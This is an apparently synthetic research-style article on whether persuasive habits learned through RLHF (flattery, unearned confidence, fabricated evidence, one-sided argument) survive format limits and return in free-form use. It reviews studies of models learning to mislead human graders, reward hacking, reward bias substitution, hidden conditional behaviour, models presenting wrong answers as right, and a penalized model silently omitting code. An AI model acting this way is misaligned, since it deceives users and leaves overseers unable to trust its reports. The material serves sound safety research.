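# Whether persuasive habits suppressed by format limits in training return in free-form use

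## Format limits in training and what they leave untested

Developers often train language models under format limits, such as a word cap, a required template, a fixed set of options, or a ban on headings and bold type. One reason is the fear that a model trained on human approval will pick up persuasive habits, such as unearned confidence, flattery, padding and one-sided argument, which win agreement whether or not the content is right. A short answer in a fixed form leaves less room for these habits. After release, though, most people meet the model in free-form use, where the length, structure and tone of answers are left to the model, and the habits may return. Published experiments appear not to have tested this directly by measuring persuasion, so the evidence comes mostly from related results on length, confidence and other kinds of misbehaviour.

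Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot whether replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump will save money. The answer depends on local energy prices and how well the house holds heat. When told to answer in one sentence, the model says that a heat pump will lower the bills. With no instruction about form, the same model compliments the homeowner on thinking ahead, lists six advantages in bold type, cites a 40 per cent saving from an unnamed study, omits the price of electricity and urges a quick decision. The one-sentence limit leaves almost no room for flattery, padding or a long run of one-sided arguments. It doesn't prevent an invented figure, which takes only a few words, or unearned confidence, which needs no extra words. The short answer is as overconfident as the long one, and perhaps more so, because qualifications are the first thing cut when words are limited.

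The same unevenness runs through all the common limits.

| Format limit | Habits the developer hopes to suppress | Habits that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Length cap, or a penalty that grows with length | Padding, piled-up arguments, flattering openings | Flat certainty, selective evidence |
| Fixed template, such as claim, evidence, confidence | Digression, emotional framing, burying the weak point | Invented evidence, an inflated confidence figure |
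| Multiple choice | All persuasion through prose | Picking the option the grader already leans towards |
| No markup | Headings, bullets and bold type that make a thin answer look organized | Anything that wording alone can carry |

Multiple choice is the strictest of these format limits and the least informative. If a model produces only answer letters during training, its developer can't see how the training has affected its prose.

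### Why training on approval can breed persuasive habits

A language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and after that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. People are too slow and expensive to grade every answer that training needs, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score R(x, y), and a standard formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

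P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)]

The model under training goes by the name of policy, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the ones with high scores. Unchecked, this can end in repetitive or garbled text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting distribution. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write the quantity that training maximizes as

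R(x, y) − λ · D_KL(π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x))

Here π_SFT is the policy after supervised fine-tuning, and π_RL is the policy being trained. D_KL measures how far apart the two are (zero when they agree), and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_SFT.

The reward depends on truth only through the judgments of the people who compared the answers, and people take shortcuts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that human graders approve flawed answers when these are assertive, sycophantic or verbose. A reward model trained on such judgments learns the same bias, and the policy can then get higher reward by exploiting it.

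Length is the easiest of these features to measure. Singhal and colleagues ran RLHF on small Llama models with three sets of preference data: WebGPT (long answers to open questions), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as the preference) and RLCD (dialogue with machine-made preferences). Answers grew longer on all three, and the WebGPT average rose from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. They then sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose among answers of similar length. That rise made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from longer answers. They also replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|, which peaks at a target length L. Simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to those of the supervised fine-tuned model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary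 RLHF. On RLCD, the length-only reward did slightly better than ordinary RLHF, 64% to 63%.

This experiment is dated, having used small models from 2023, and it bears only partly on persuasion. The judges were language models, which may themselves score long answers higher, and a longer answer can simply contain more information. The experiment does show that a reward based only on length can reproduce most of the measured gain. But the answers also changed in ways other than length. On WebGPT, the length-only reward produced answers averaging 118 tokens, and these did better against the SFT model than the longest of eight SFT answers, which averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steers the policy away from repetition and towards more descriptive answers.

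Singhal and colleagues also tried their own format limit, adding (1 − len(y)/N)σ to the reward, where N is the length they did not want answers to exceed and σ tracks the spread of recent rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed because reward stopped rising. On RLCD it partly worked: answers averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 under standard RLHF and 59 before RLHF, and the simulated judges chose them over the standard model's answers 44% of the time. Across their changes to the reinforcement-learning stage, length still accounted for most of whatever gain remained. The penalty reduced the habit of writing long answers but did not change the reward model that caused it. Rebalancing the preference data so that longer answers no longer won more often did better on Stack, where answers were shorter than the SFT model's and the judges preferred them to standard RLHF answers 57% of the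 time. On WebGPT, rebalancing left the reward model barely more accurate than chance.

### Evidence that people are misled

Wen and colleagues tested persuasion directly on human readers. In their question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained it with RLHF against two reward models, one fitted to human verdicts on this kind of task and a general one fitted to public votes on chatbot answers. In a programming task, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, a stand-in for the quick checks that people run. With access to the story, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, among problems that the model got wrong both before and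 after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

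RLHF hardly changed how often the model was correct, but it made the model better at arguing for wrong answers. The model had also fabricated evidence before RLHF, sometimes so clumsily that readers noticed. Afterwards its fabrications looked relevant, its arguments were consistent and its fallacies were subtle. Its wrong programs became harder to read, yet they passed the tests that the students wrote. Few of these habits depend on length, since an invented statistic, for example, fits in a sentence.

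Researchers who later re-ran the code dispute how much of this comes from ordinary RLHF. They found that the reward models in the question-answering runs never received the story. The policy received only the opening, which they estimate was too short to determine the answer in 86 to 89% of cases. When neither model has enough text to determine the answer, sounding convincing is about the only way to raise the reward. The researchers then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model that could fit it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, whereas it had stayed near chance in the original runs. When they cut the story again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed low. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. They repeated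 only the runs with the general reward model and did not include human readers.

Wen and colleagues replied that flawed supervision was part of the design. They argued that people short of time cannot check long documents either, and that nobody prompted or trained the model to deceive. They also said that popular training software commonly truncates inputs. The critics accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the size of the effect and the description of the pipeline as "standard". They seem to be right on both points. The percentages above are a poor forecast for a well-built system, but they remain relevant where graders cannot verify what they read. Developers also have the most reason to want a format limit in those cases.

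The programming runs had an accidental limit of this kind, because the training setup cut programs off at 384 tokens. The critics suspect that this pushed the policy towards dense code that people find hard to check. If so, the length limit helped create a misleading habit, but nobody has tested this.

### Where the safeguard comes from

The idea of protecting a human judge by limiting what reaches them comes partly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) collects essays on an approach in which an overseer splits large questions into small ones and delegates them. His essay *Universality and Security Amplification* addresses the danger of an "attack", a sequence of messages, such as a clever argument for sabotage, that makes a cooperative agent stop cooperating. He proposes splitting every question until no piece is complex enough to hold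 an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. These figures are intuitions, and even the higher one would be a severe limit, since two arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 already allow 10⁸ combinations. The arrangement, which became known as low-bandwidth oversight, also reduces ability, since an overseer who never sees a whole sentence translates badly. The restriction on Christiano's overseer is permanent, unlike a format limit in training, which a developer lifts on release.

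In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who could not read the underlying story. They compared this with a "consultant", a single model arguing for one answer. Debaters had 150 words per argument and consultants 300, so three rounds came to at most 900 words either way. The limits kept the amount of information equal and countered the tendency of model judges to favour longer arguments, although 56% of the human judges who answered a survey found longer debate arguments easier to judge. The cap did not stop persuasion, since 300 words leave plenty of room for selective quotation. When the researchers selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness, the model judge became less accurate. In 74% of the wrong verdicts that human judges reached after a consultancy, the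 judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Human judges did better when the model had an opponent, with 88% accuracy in debate against 78% with a consultant. In the main experiments, the researchers applied the cap while the models were running and picked the best of several sampled arguments. They did not train a model under the cap and then lift it.

### Removed, hidden or replaced

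When a persuasive habit disappears from a model's answers under a format limit, it may have been removed, hidden or replaced. It is removed if it is gone in every format. It is hidden if it survives outside the trained format. This is a case of conditional behaviour, which appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. The habit is replaced if the model has exchanged it for another persuasive habit, such as flat certainty instead of flattery. This can happen through reward bias substitution, in which optimization pressure shifts from a penalized feature to another that the reward model also scores highly.

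Distinguishing whether training removed, hid or replaced a habit requires measuring both formats on the same questions. For example, a model might open with praise for the user in 50 of 100 answers, with or without a 150-word cap. Training under the cap then lowers the figure for capped answers to 10. If the figure for free-form answers also drops to 10, and no other persuasive habit has grown, the habit looks removed. If it stays at 50, the habit is hidden. If it drops to 30, the carry-over is half, because free-form praise fell half as much as capped praise. In replacement, praise falls but another habit, such as unsupported certainty, rises, possibly within the capped answers. A count of flattering openings would miss this, but an outcome measure, such as the share of wrong answers that readers accept, is more likely to catch it.

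A model limited to multiple-choice answers cannot flatter, so a flattery rate of zero in that format doesn't show what the model has learned. Because RLHF can itself create persuasive habits, a developer needs to compare the model's free-form answers both with those of the starting model and with those of a second copy trained on the same approval signal without the format limit. If the two trained models flatter equally often in free-form use, the limit had no effect outside its own format. If the second copy has come to flatter more and the limited model has not, the limit kept a habit from forming, even though the limited model itself shows no change.

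## How the limit is imposed and what training then changes

Whether a suppressed habit returns depends partly on how the developer imposes the limit. To get 50-word answers during training, a developer can ask for them in the prompt, supply short example answers, subtract reward for length, or have software restrict the output. All four methods may produce similar answers, but the model learns different things from them because training associates each answer with the prompt before it.

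| Way of imposing the limit | Visible in the prompt? | What the update reinforces |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, such as "answer in one sentence" | Yes | The best-scoring answers among those that obey, or the example answers, given the instruction |
| Short example answers with no instruction | No | Short answers to ordinary prompts |
| Length penalty in the reward | No | Answers to ordinary prompts that score well for their length |
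| Truncation or a constrained decoder | No, unless the prompt also states the limit | Strong openings, or the best of the permitted options |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model already obeys an instruction to answer in one sentence, every answer in the group is one sentence long, so brevity can't make any of them score higher than the others. The update reinforces whatever else distinguishes the high-scoring answers. For the homeowner with the gas boiler, "a heat pump will lower your bills" may score higher than "a heat pump may lower your bills, depending on electricity prices". Training would then strengthen unwarranted confidence and barely change the length of the model's answers.

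Short example answers without an instruction change the model's default. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, writes supervised fine-tuning as a search for the parameters θ that maximize

Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

which is the summed log-probability of each example answer yᵢ given its prompt xᵢ. When xᵢ is a bare question, nothing in the prompt accounts for the shortness of yᵢ, and the model comes to answer bare questions briefly. It also picks up the tone of the examples, so their authors need to keep flattery and false certainty out of them.

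A length penalty acts on ordinary prompts too. In the simplest form, which *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) includes as a baseline, the developer subtracts 0.001 times the length from the reward, so that 100 extra tokens cost 0.1 points. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a version for tasks with checkable answers. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

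1 − α · σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same prompt, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer scores zero at any length, so this design does not directly train the model to shorten long, persuasive wrong answers.

Changing the reward can control length in free-form answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard GRPO training raised the average length of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. When the researchers rescaled the reward to discourage needless length, the average ended at 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The score doesn't show whether the answers became more flattering or more certain.

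The effect of truncation depends on how the grader treats an unfinished answer. If the grader marks fragments down, truncation works something like a steep length penalty, and the model learns to finish early. The model is under no pressure to be brief if the grader scores the fragment as it stands. In that case, the update reinforces the tokens before the cut and doesn't directly train what the model would have written next. After release, the model writes past the old cut-off, where no grader has scored its text.

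A constrained decoder blocks every token outside a permitted set and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the model would begin with prose 90% of the time and with one of the letters A to D 10% of the time. The decoder blocks the prose, and training shifts probability among the letters. If the training code calculates its update from the rescaled probabilities, the update doesn't directly change the model's scores for prose tokens. If the code uses the full probabilities, reinforcing one letter also makes prose less likely. But under GRPO, discouraging the letters with below-average rewards makes prose more likely, and for one-letter answers the two effects cancel. Either way, once the developer turns the decoder off, the model may be about as likely to begin with prose as it was before training.

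### The optimum for each prompt

The objective behind RLHF, reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on human preferences without a separate reward model, gives it as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues write these as π_SFT, R and λ. Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1, so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β).

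Fan derives the formula by maximizing the RLHF objective for a fixed prompt, under the condition that the probabilities of all answers sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(π/π_ref) = r/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials then gives the formula. Because the objective is strictly concave, no other policy scores as high on it.

If the starting model is equally likely to give the homeowner a plain answer or a flattering one, and the reward model scores the flattering one a point higher, then with β = 1 the optimal odds of flattery are e to 1, or about 73%. With β = 0.5 the share is 88%, and with β = 0.1 it exceeds 99.99%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a large β keeps the policy near the reference, while a β near zero concentrates it on the answers with the highest reward. An answer with zero probability at the start still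 has zero probability at the optimum, so this kind of training amplifies habits that the starting model already shows, however rarely.

A length penalty of c per token splits the exponential in two:

exp(r/β) · exp(−c · length/β)

With c = 0.001 and β = 0.05, an answer 100 tokens longer than another with the same reward keeps only 14% of its relative probability. But the factor exp(r/β) is unchanged, so if the reward model scores flattery higher, a short flattering answer keeps its full advantage over an equally short plain one. Training can therefore still shift answers towards other features that the reward model scores highly, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes.

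Objectives of this kind "decompose over prompts" (*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, 2026), so each prompt is a separate problem and every term in the solution refers to a single prompt. The heat-pump question with "answer in one sentence" attached is a different prompt from the bare question. The objective averages only over training prompts. If all of them carry the instruction, the bare question has no weight, and flattering the homeowner in answer to it doesn't change the policy's score. We therefore can't predict from the objective whether the habit will return.

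The formula also assumes that the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt independently, which a neural network can't do. Fan adds that practical algorithms, including GRPO, optimize approximations to this objective and may not reach the optimum.

### How a change spreads to other prompts

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update made on one prompt alters its answers to others. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives the size of this effect for a single small training step. Leaving out the token-by-token detail, the change at a prompt x is

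Δ log π(·|x) ≈ (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢ · K(x, xᵢ) · (push towards answer i)

where η is the learning rate, N the number of training prompts and rᵢ the reward for answer i after the KL charge. K measures how similarly the network processes two prompts (its technical name is the empirical neural tangent kernel). When K is near zero, training on xᵢ leaves x alone. When it is large, an answer that training reinforces at xᵢ becomes more likely at x too.

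One part of K compares the network's internal feature vectors, which tend to point in similar directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, Tomihari found an average similarity between different samples of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, two small open models. When these similarities are never negative, this part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token, regardless of the prompt. A second part of K compares gradients and can draw finer distinctions. Some spread from one prompt to another therefore seems normal, but the equation can't predict how much there will be after thousands of steps, because K changes during training.

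*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), a theoretical paper on a modified form of preference training, extends its performance guarantee to new prompts only if the training prompts cover them well. If every training prompt includes an instruction to answer in one sentence, the training set covers prompts with no length instruction poorly. A length penalty on ordinary questions avoids this problem, since the prompts in training and in free-form use can be the same.

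### The window-shifting experiments

Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh, in *Research note on window shifting training*, measured how a change in response length learned under one prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 500 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, each paired with a model-written answer. They excluded prompts that allow only short answers, such as requests for a haiku. In all but one condition, they put a phrase about length before the prompt, ranging from "Respond briefly:" to a request for the most detailed answer possible. They sorted the phrases into six groups of four, ordered by how much GPT-4.1 wrote in response.

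The researchers chose separately the phrase that produced the training answers, the phrase that stood beside them in training, and the phrase used in the test. They could thus pair short answers with a request for long ones. What mattered most was the gap between the length requested and the length shown. Let L_asked be the average length that the original model writes under the training phrase, and L_shown the average length of the training answers. Averaged over the test phrases, the result was roughly

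L_after / L_before ≈ (L_asked / L_shown)^−0.5

On a log-log plot, this is a straight line with a slope of about −0.5. Training on answers a quarter as long as the phrase would normally produce halved the length of the model's later answers, while training on answers longer than the phrase called for made later answers longer.

Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh offer two overlapping explanations. The first is that if the phrase already produces short answers, the short training examples are already likely outputs, so the update has little to correct. (Inoculation prompting, which requests an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to learn it as a default, relies on the same effect.) The second is that fine-tuning pulls the model's answers under the training phrase towards the examples, and its answers under other phrases shift in the same direction. If the model matched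 the examples perfectly and the ratios between phrases stayed fixed, the slope would be −1. The observed slope is about half that, which could reflect incomplete learning under the training phrase, incomplete carry-over to other phrases, or both.

The pattern held in four other models, for which the researchers used fairly short training answers.

| Model | Slope | Share of variation explained by the line (R²) |
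|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.47 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.43 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −0.43 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.42 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.42 | 0.92 |

A hypothetical model writes 400 tokens by default and 50 when told to be brief. If its developer fine-tunes it on 50-token answers and keeps the instruction to be brief in every prompt, the length requested matches the length shown, so there is no gap and free answers should stay near 400 tokens. If the developer trains on the same answers without the instruction, the ratio is 400/50 = 8. Since 8^−0.5 is about 0.35, the predicted length of a free answer is about 140 tokens. The slopes in the table give slightly higher figures, between 151 and 167.

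The estimate of 140 may still be too high. The slope averages over all test phrases, but the shift was largest when the test phrase matched the training phrase and weaker for phrases further from it. In the second version of the example, prompts have the same form in training and in free-form use, so the drop could exceed the average. Longer examples also produced slightly longer answers, even at the same ratio.

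Training under a mismatched phrase also made the model worse at following length instructions. To measure this, the researchers divided the standard deviation of answer lengths across the test phrases by the mean length. A low value means the model writes about the same amount regardless of the length requested. GPT-4.1 scored 0.81 before this training.

| Phrase during training | After fairly short examples | After long examples |
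|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Short | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Fairly short | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Medium | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Fairly long | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Long | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Very long | 0.29 | 0.58 |

A model trained on short examples paired with a request for very long answers hardly adjusted its length when asked. A model trained on the same examples with no length phrase remained as responsive to length requests as before. This matters after release because a model that is brief by default but still expands on request can produce long answers, which have room for padding and flattery. Mismatched phrases also brought little benefit at the extremes. When asked for short answers, the model trained on fairly short examples with a "long" phrase wrote 19.0% less than the original, and the one trained with no phrase wrote 20.1% less.

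The rule may not hold for persuasion, since Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh didn't find the pattern in the one other behaviour they tested, which was reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). They gave GPT-4.1 programming problems with three visible tests, one of them deliberately wrong, and counted a program as a hack if it passed all three. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 honest solutions under system prompts that encouraged hacking, discouraged it or did not mention it. Hacking fell sharply under most test prompts, and by a similar amount whichever system prompt the training had used. If the rule did hold for persuasion, one-sentence examples with a matching instruction would leave no gap in flattery, because one-sentence answers contain little of it, and the habit would survive in free-form use. The reward hacking result is more hopeful for a developer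 who relies on an instruction, since good behaviour learned under one prompt carried over to others.

Persuasive habits could follow either pattern. The length experiments used supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers, whereas RLHF trains a model on its own answers. When the prompt includes an instruction, those answers start at about the length the instruction produces, so the gap starts near zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh expect reinforcement learning to damage instruction-following more, but did not test this.

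### Behaviour that the reward leaves open

If training doesn't constrain the tone of free-form answers, repeating it may not produce the same tone. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model that fails a task admits it, a question closely related to unearned confidence. Their main task, Countdown, requires an arithmetic expression that reaches a target using four given numbers. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 865 correct solutions and 135 honest reports of failure. They then applied GRPO with a reward for solving the problem, none for admitting failure, and no KL penalty.

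Across 20 repetitions, the models solved between 34% and 49% of a set of difficult test problems and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Ten runs ended above the starting model's admission rate of 68% and ten below it. When the models didn't admit failure, they either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as right. These false claims made up 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run. A developer who compares one model trained under a format limit with one trained without it could mistake this kind of variation for an effect of the limit.

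Very small differences in training could change the admission rate substantially. Six configurations used the same random seed and data order but grouped the software's calculations differently, which changed how numbers were rounded. Their admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. Feng and colleagues also restarted training from a saved midpoint and changed only the randomness in later samples. In the most extreme of eight such tests, ten continuations ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%.

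GRPO also penalized honest admissions as a side effect, because they occur in failed answers. These answers score below the group's average, so the update lowers the probability of all their tokens, including those in the admission. When the researchers exempted the admission from this penalty in a pilot with three pairs of runs, the admission rate rose by 19 points on average. Larger follow-ups did not show that the exemption reliably reduced the variation between runs.

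The Countdown examples had taught the model to start a new paragraph before reporting a failure. Inserting that paragraph break into later answers made the model admit failure more often and more consistently. Also adding a message that the answer was wrong did not improve consistency further. A template that forbids the break might therefore suppress honest admissions along with padding. However, Feng and colleagues did not test a format limit, and in their other tasks the weak point was something other than the paragraph break.

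To check whether the instability was specific to admitting failure, they trained models to use a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90%. They then ended each prompt with one of two markers and trained the model to use the phrase after marker A and omit it after marker B. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly halfway through training, and 19 still did at the end. An instruction to answer in one sentence is a similar cue, and training can make models respond to it very reliably. But if every training prompt includes that instruction, the tone of answers to prompts without it is more like the phrase before the markers were added, when no rule determined its use.

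The experiments used small models on tasks with checkable answers, and smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread. Where the spread did appear, Feng and colleagues reduced it by restoring the KL penalty for failed answers in the correct format. In the 1.5B model, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.189 to 0.089, while the average rate changed little and the model solved somewhat fewer problems. In a 7B model, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.09, and false claims of success dropped from 27% to 14% of failures. The penalty stabilizes behaviour by keeping the model near its starting point, so it would also tend to preserve any persuasive habits the model started with.

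## Whether length and format habits carry over to other formats

Training under a format limit can change answers that the limit never covered. Researchers call this near transfer when the change spreads to tasks that resemble the training task, and far transfer when it spreads to tasks that don't. For example, a model that learned to answer medical questions briefly might also answer legal questions briefly, which is near transfer, or write plainer essays, which is far transfer. Free-form use involves both, because people ask a released model for things its training prompts never included.

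### From one sentence pattern to another

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested the smallest departures from the training task, in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. A correct sentence earned 1 point, minus λ for each token. The model could phrase most events in two ways, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote", and both counted as correct, so the penalty acted only on wording. They tried four values of λ from 0 to 0.1, with and without a KL penalty, and ran each combination three times. They then tested the model on new sentences of the kinds it had trained on and on six constructions that the training had not targeted.

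| Construction | Example | Tokens saved | Shift towards the shorter form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | the book (that) the professor wrote | 1 | Yes |
| Trained | knew (that) the answer was wrong | 1 | Yes |
| Trained | gave his wife a gift / gave a gift to his wife | 1 | Yes |
| Similar | was sure (that) the door was locked | 1 | Yes |
| Similar | spoke slowly so (that) we could follow | 1 | Yes |
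| Unrelated | the old house's roof / the roof of the old house | 1 | Only without a KL penalty |
| Unrelated | ate all (of) the cookies | 1 | No, but the starting model already preferred the shorter form |
| Unrelated | a branch hit it / it was hit by a branch | 2 | No |
| Unrelated | left early (in order) to catch the train | 2 | No |

The formula for the optimal policy implies that a KL penalty limits the shift towards the shorter form. If two correct forms start out equally likely and differ by one token, then at the β of 0.04 that Clark and colleagues used, the shorter one's probability would rise to 56% for λ = 0.01 and 92% for λ = 0.1. Without the KL penalty, the shift has no such limit, and the model used the shorter form more than 98% of the time at every positive λ for the two trained constructions with an optional "that". With neither a KL penalty nor a length penalty, the preference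 ended anywhere between 0% and 100% depending on the random seed, much as the rate of honest admissions drifted in the Countdown runs of Feng and colleagues.

The spread followed similarity to the training examples more than the amount of text saved. Dropping "in order" saves twice as much as dropping "that", yet the model didn't learn to do it. This fits Tomihari's equation, in which an update spreads more to a new prompt the more similarly the network processes it to the training prompt. Even the unrelated constructions were fairly close to the training task. The instructions stayed the same, and the transfer tests compared the probabilities of two given sentences instead of letting the model write. An open conversation differs much more from the one-sentence replies used in training.

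Clark and colleagues suspect that a similar pressure has shaped the prose of far larger models. They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models and translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly keeps the meaning but replaces the wording with more common forms. For most of the nine largest models, rare word pairs and relative clauses without "that" were more frequent in the original text than in the translations. In Olmo 3, a family of open models, the effects grew from the base model to the chat model to the reasoning model. This is consistent with the idea that training on mathematics and code, where no reader has to follow the prose, changes how models write in conversation, but the stages of Olmo differ in more than length pressure. The trend also isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than the older Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons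 of difficulty.

### From mathematics to other tasks

In early 2026, two researchers tested whether length habits carry over to a format less like the one used in training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on 2,400 mathematics problems, with a penalty that lowered the reward more for longer correct answers. Length included the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The largest cut left the output at about 15% of its original length.

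They then gave the model multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, first without a hint and then with one, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. When the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning openly relied on the hint. Open reliance on the hint became more common as the penalty grew stronger, roughly in line with how much the mathematics answers had shortened. Two other small models behaved the same way.

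The starting model may already have disclosed more in its shorter answers, in which case a model that writes short answers more often would also disclose more often. To check, the researchers took the starting model's disclosure rate at each length and applied it to the lengths that the trained model produced. This predicted about 41% of the rise in disclosure at the strongest penalty. The researchers did not find the cause of the other 59%, which length could not explain. A developer therefore can't safely use the way flattery varies with length in the starting model to calculate how much flattery a length penalty will remove.

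Earlier work had reported the opposite, that disclosure fell under a length penalty. It had counted keywords such as "professor", so a model that mentioned the hint but claimed to ignore it still counted as open. When the two researchers used a similar definition, they largely reproduced the earlier figures. They also asked the models directly whether the hint had mattered, and the penalized model admitted it more often, even about reasoning that the starting model had written. This is encouraging for honesty, since a model that admits the real reason for its answer is not inventing a better one. However, the main test examined the model's reasoning, which users may never see, and the training did not reward the model for winning approval.

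Two other tests came closer to free-form use. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the model gave more curt refusals and fewer explained ones, while its overall refusal rate barely changed. On 100 real chat requests, a model judge compared the penalized model with a copy given the same amount of training without the penalty. The judge's ratings showed almost no difference in confident falsehoods, confusion, hostile tone or the amount of information. But 100 requests would reveal only large differences, and the comparison did not cover flattery or one-sided argument.

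### A strategy that came back on request

The same experiment produced a clear case of a suppressed habit returning. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked it to count the errors. Before the mathematics training, the model recited the text, checking each word, and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with a length penalty, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its wrong answers, it had checked the text a paragraph at a time, which took far fewer tokens, and had reported no errors. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, the model went back to checking each word.

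The length penalty hid the word-by-word strategy but did not remove it. The training prompts contained no instruction to be brief, so the penalty changed what the model did by default, and a few words in a new prompt were enough to change it back. A length penalty on ordinary questions is otherwise the more promising kind of limit, but a single request may still bring back the old behaviour.

The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one text with one error and about 100 answers per model. The drop of 10 points is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. The paragraph shortcut accounts for only about eight wrong answers, so the default had moved only part of the way. The added request also came close to naming the missing strategy. People seldom ask a chatbot to flatter them, but they do ask it to go into detail, make the case for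 a purchase or sound more enthusiastic, and any of these requests might bring back a persuasive habit in the same way. The starting model also had a firmly established strategy to return to. If a format limit keeps a persuasive habit from forming, a new prompt may have little to revive.

A programming test suggests what a penalized model leaves out. The researchers asked for a revised version of a block of code with one function moved. On two tasks, a more heavily penalized model often stopped early and omitted functions that needed no change. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function did need an edit, the model's success rate recovered fully. The model was cutting text it could treat as redundant, and its reasoning did not mention the omission. In an advisory answer, the text it treats as redundant might be a compliment or the warning that savings depend on electricity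 prices, and a reward for correct mathematics does not encourage the model to keep either.

### From multiple choice to free-form answers

In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 7B reasoning model on open mathematics questions and another on the same questions with five options each. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. They then gave both copies open requests from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of instructions to chatbots. The copy trained on multiple choice wrote concise, structured answers and tended to compare several approaches early on, while the copy trained on open questions followed one approach at greater length. The multiple-choice copy used "wait", a word such models write when they go back to check a step, 1.89 times per answer, compared with 8.76 for the other copy.

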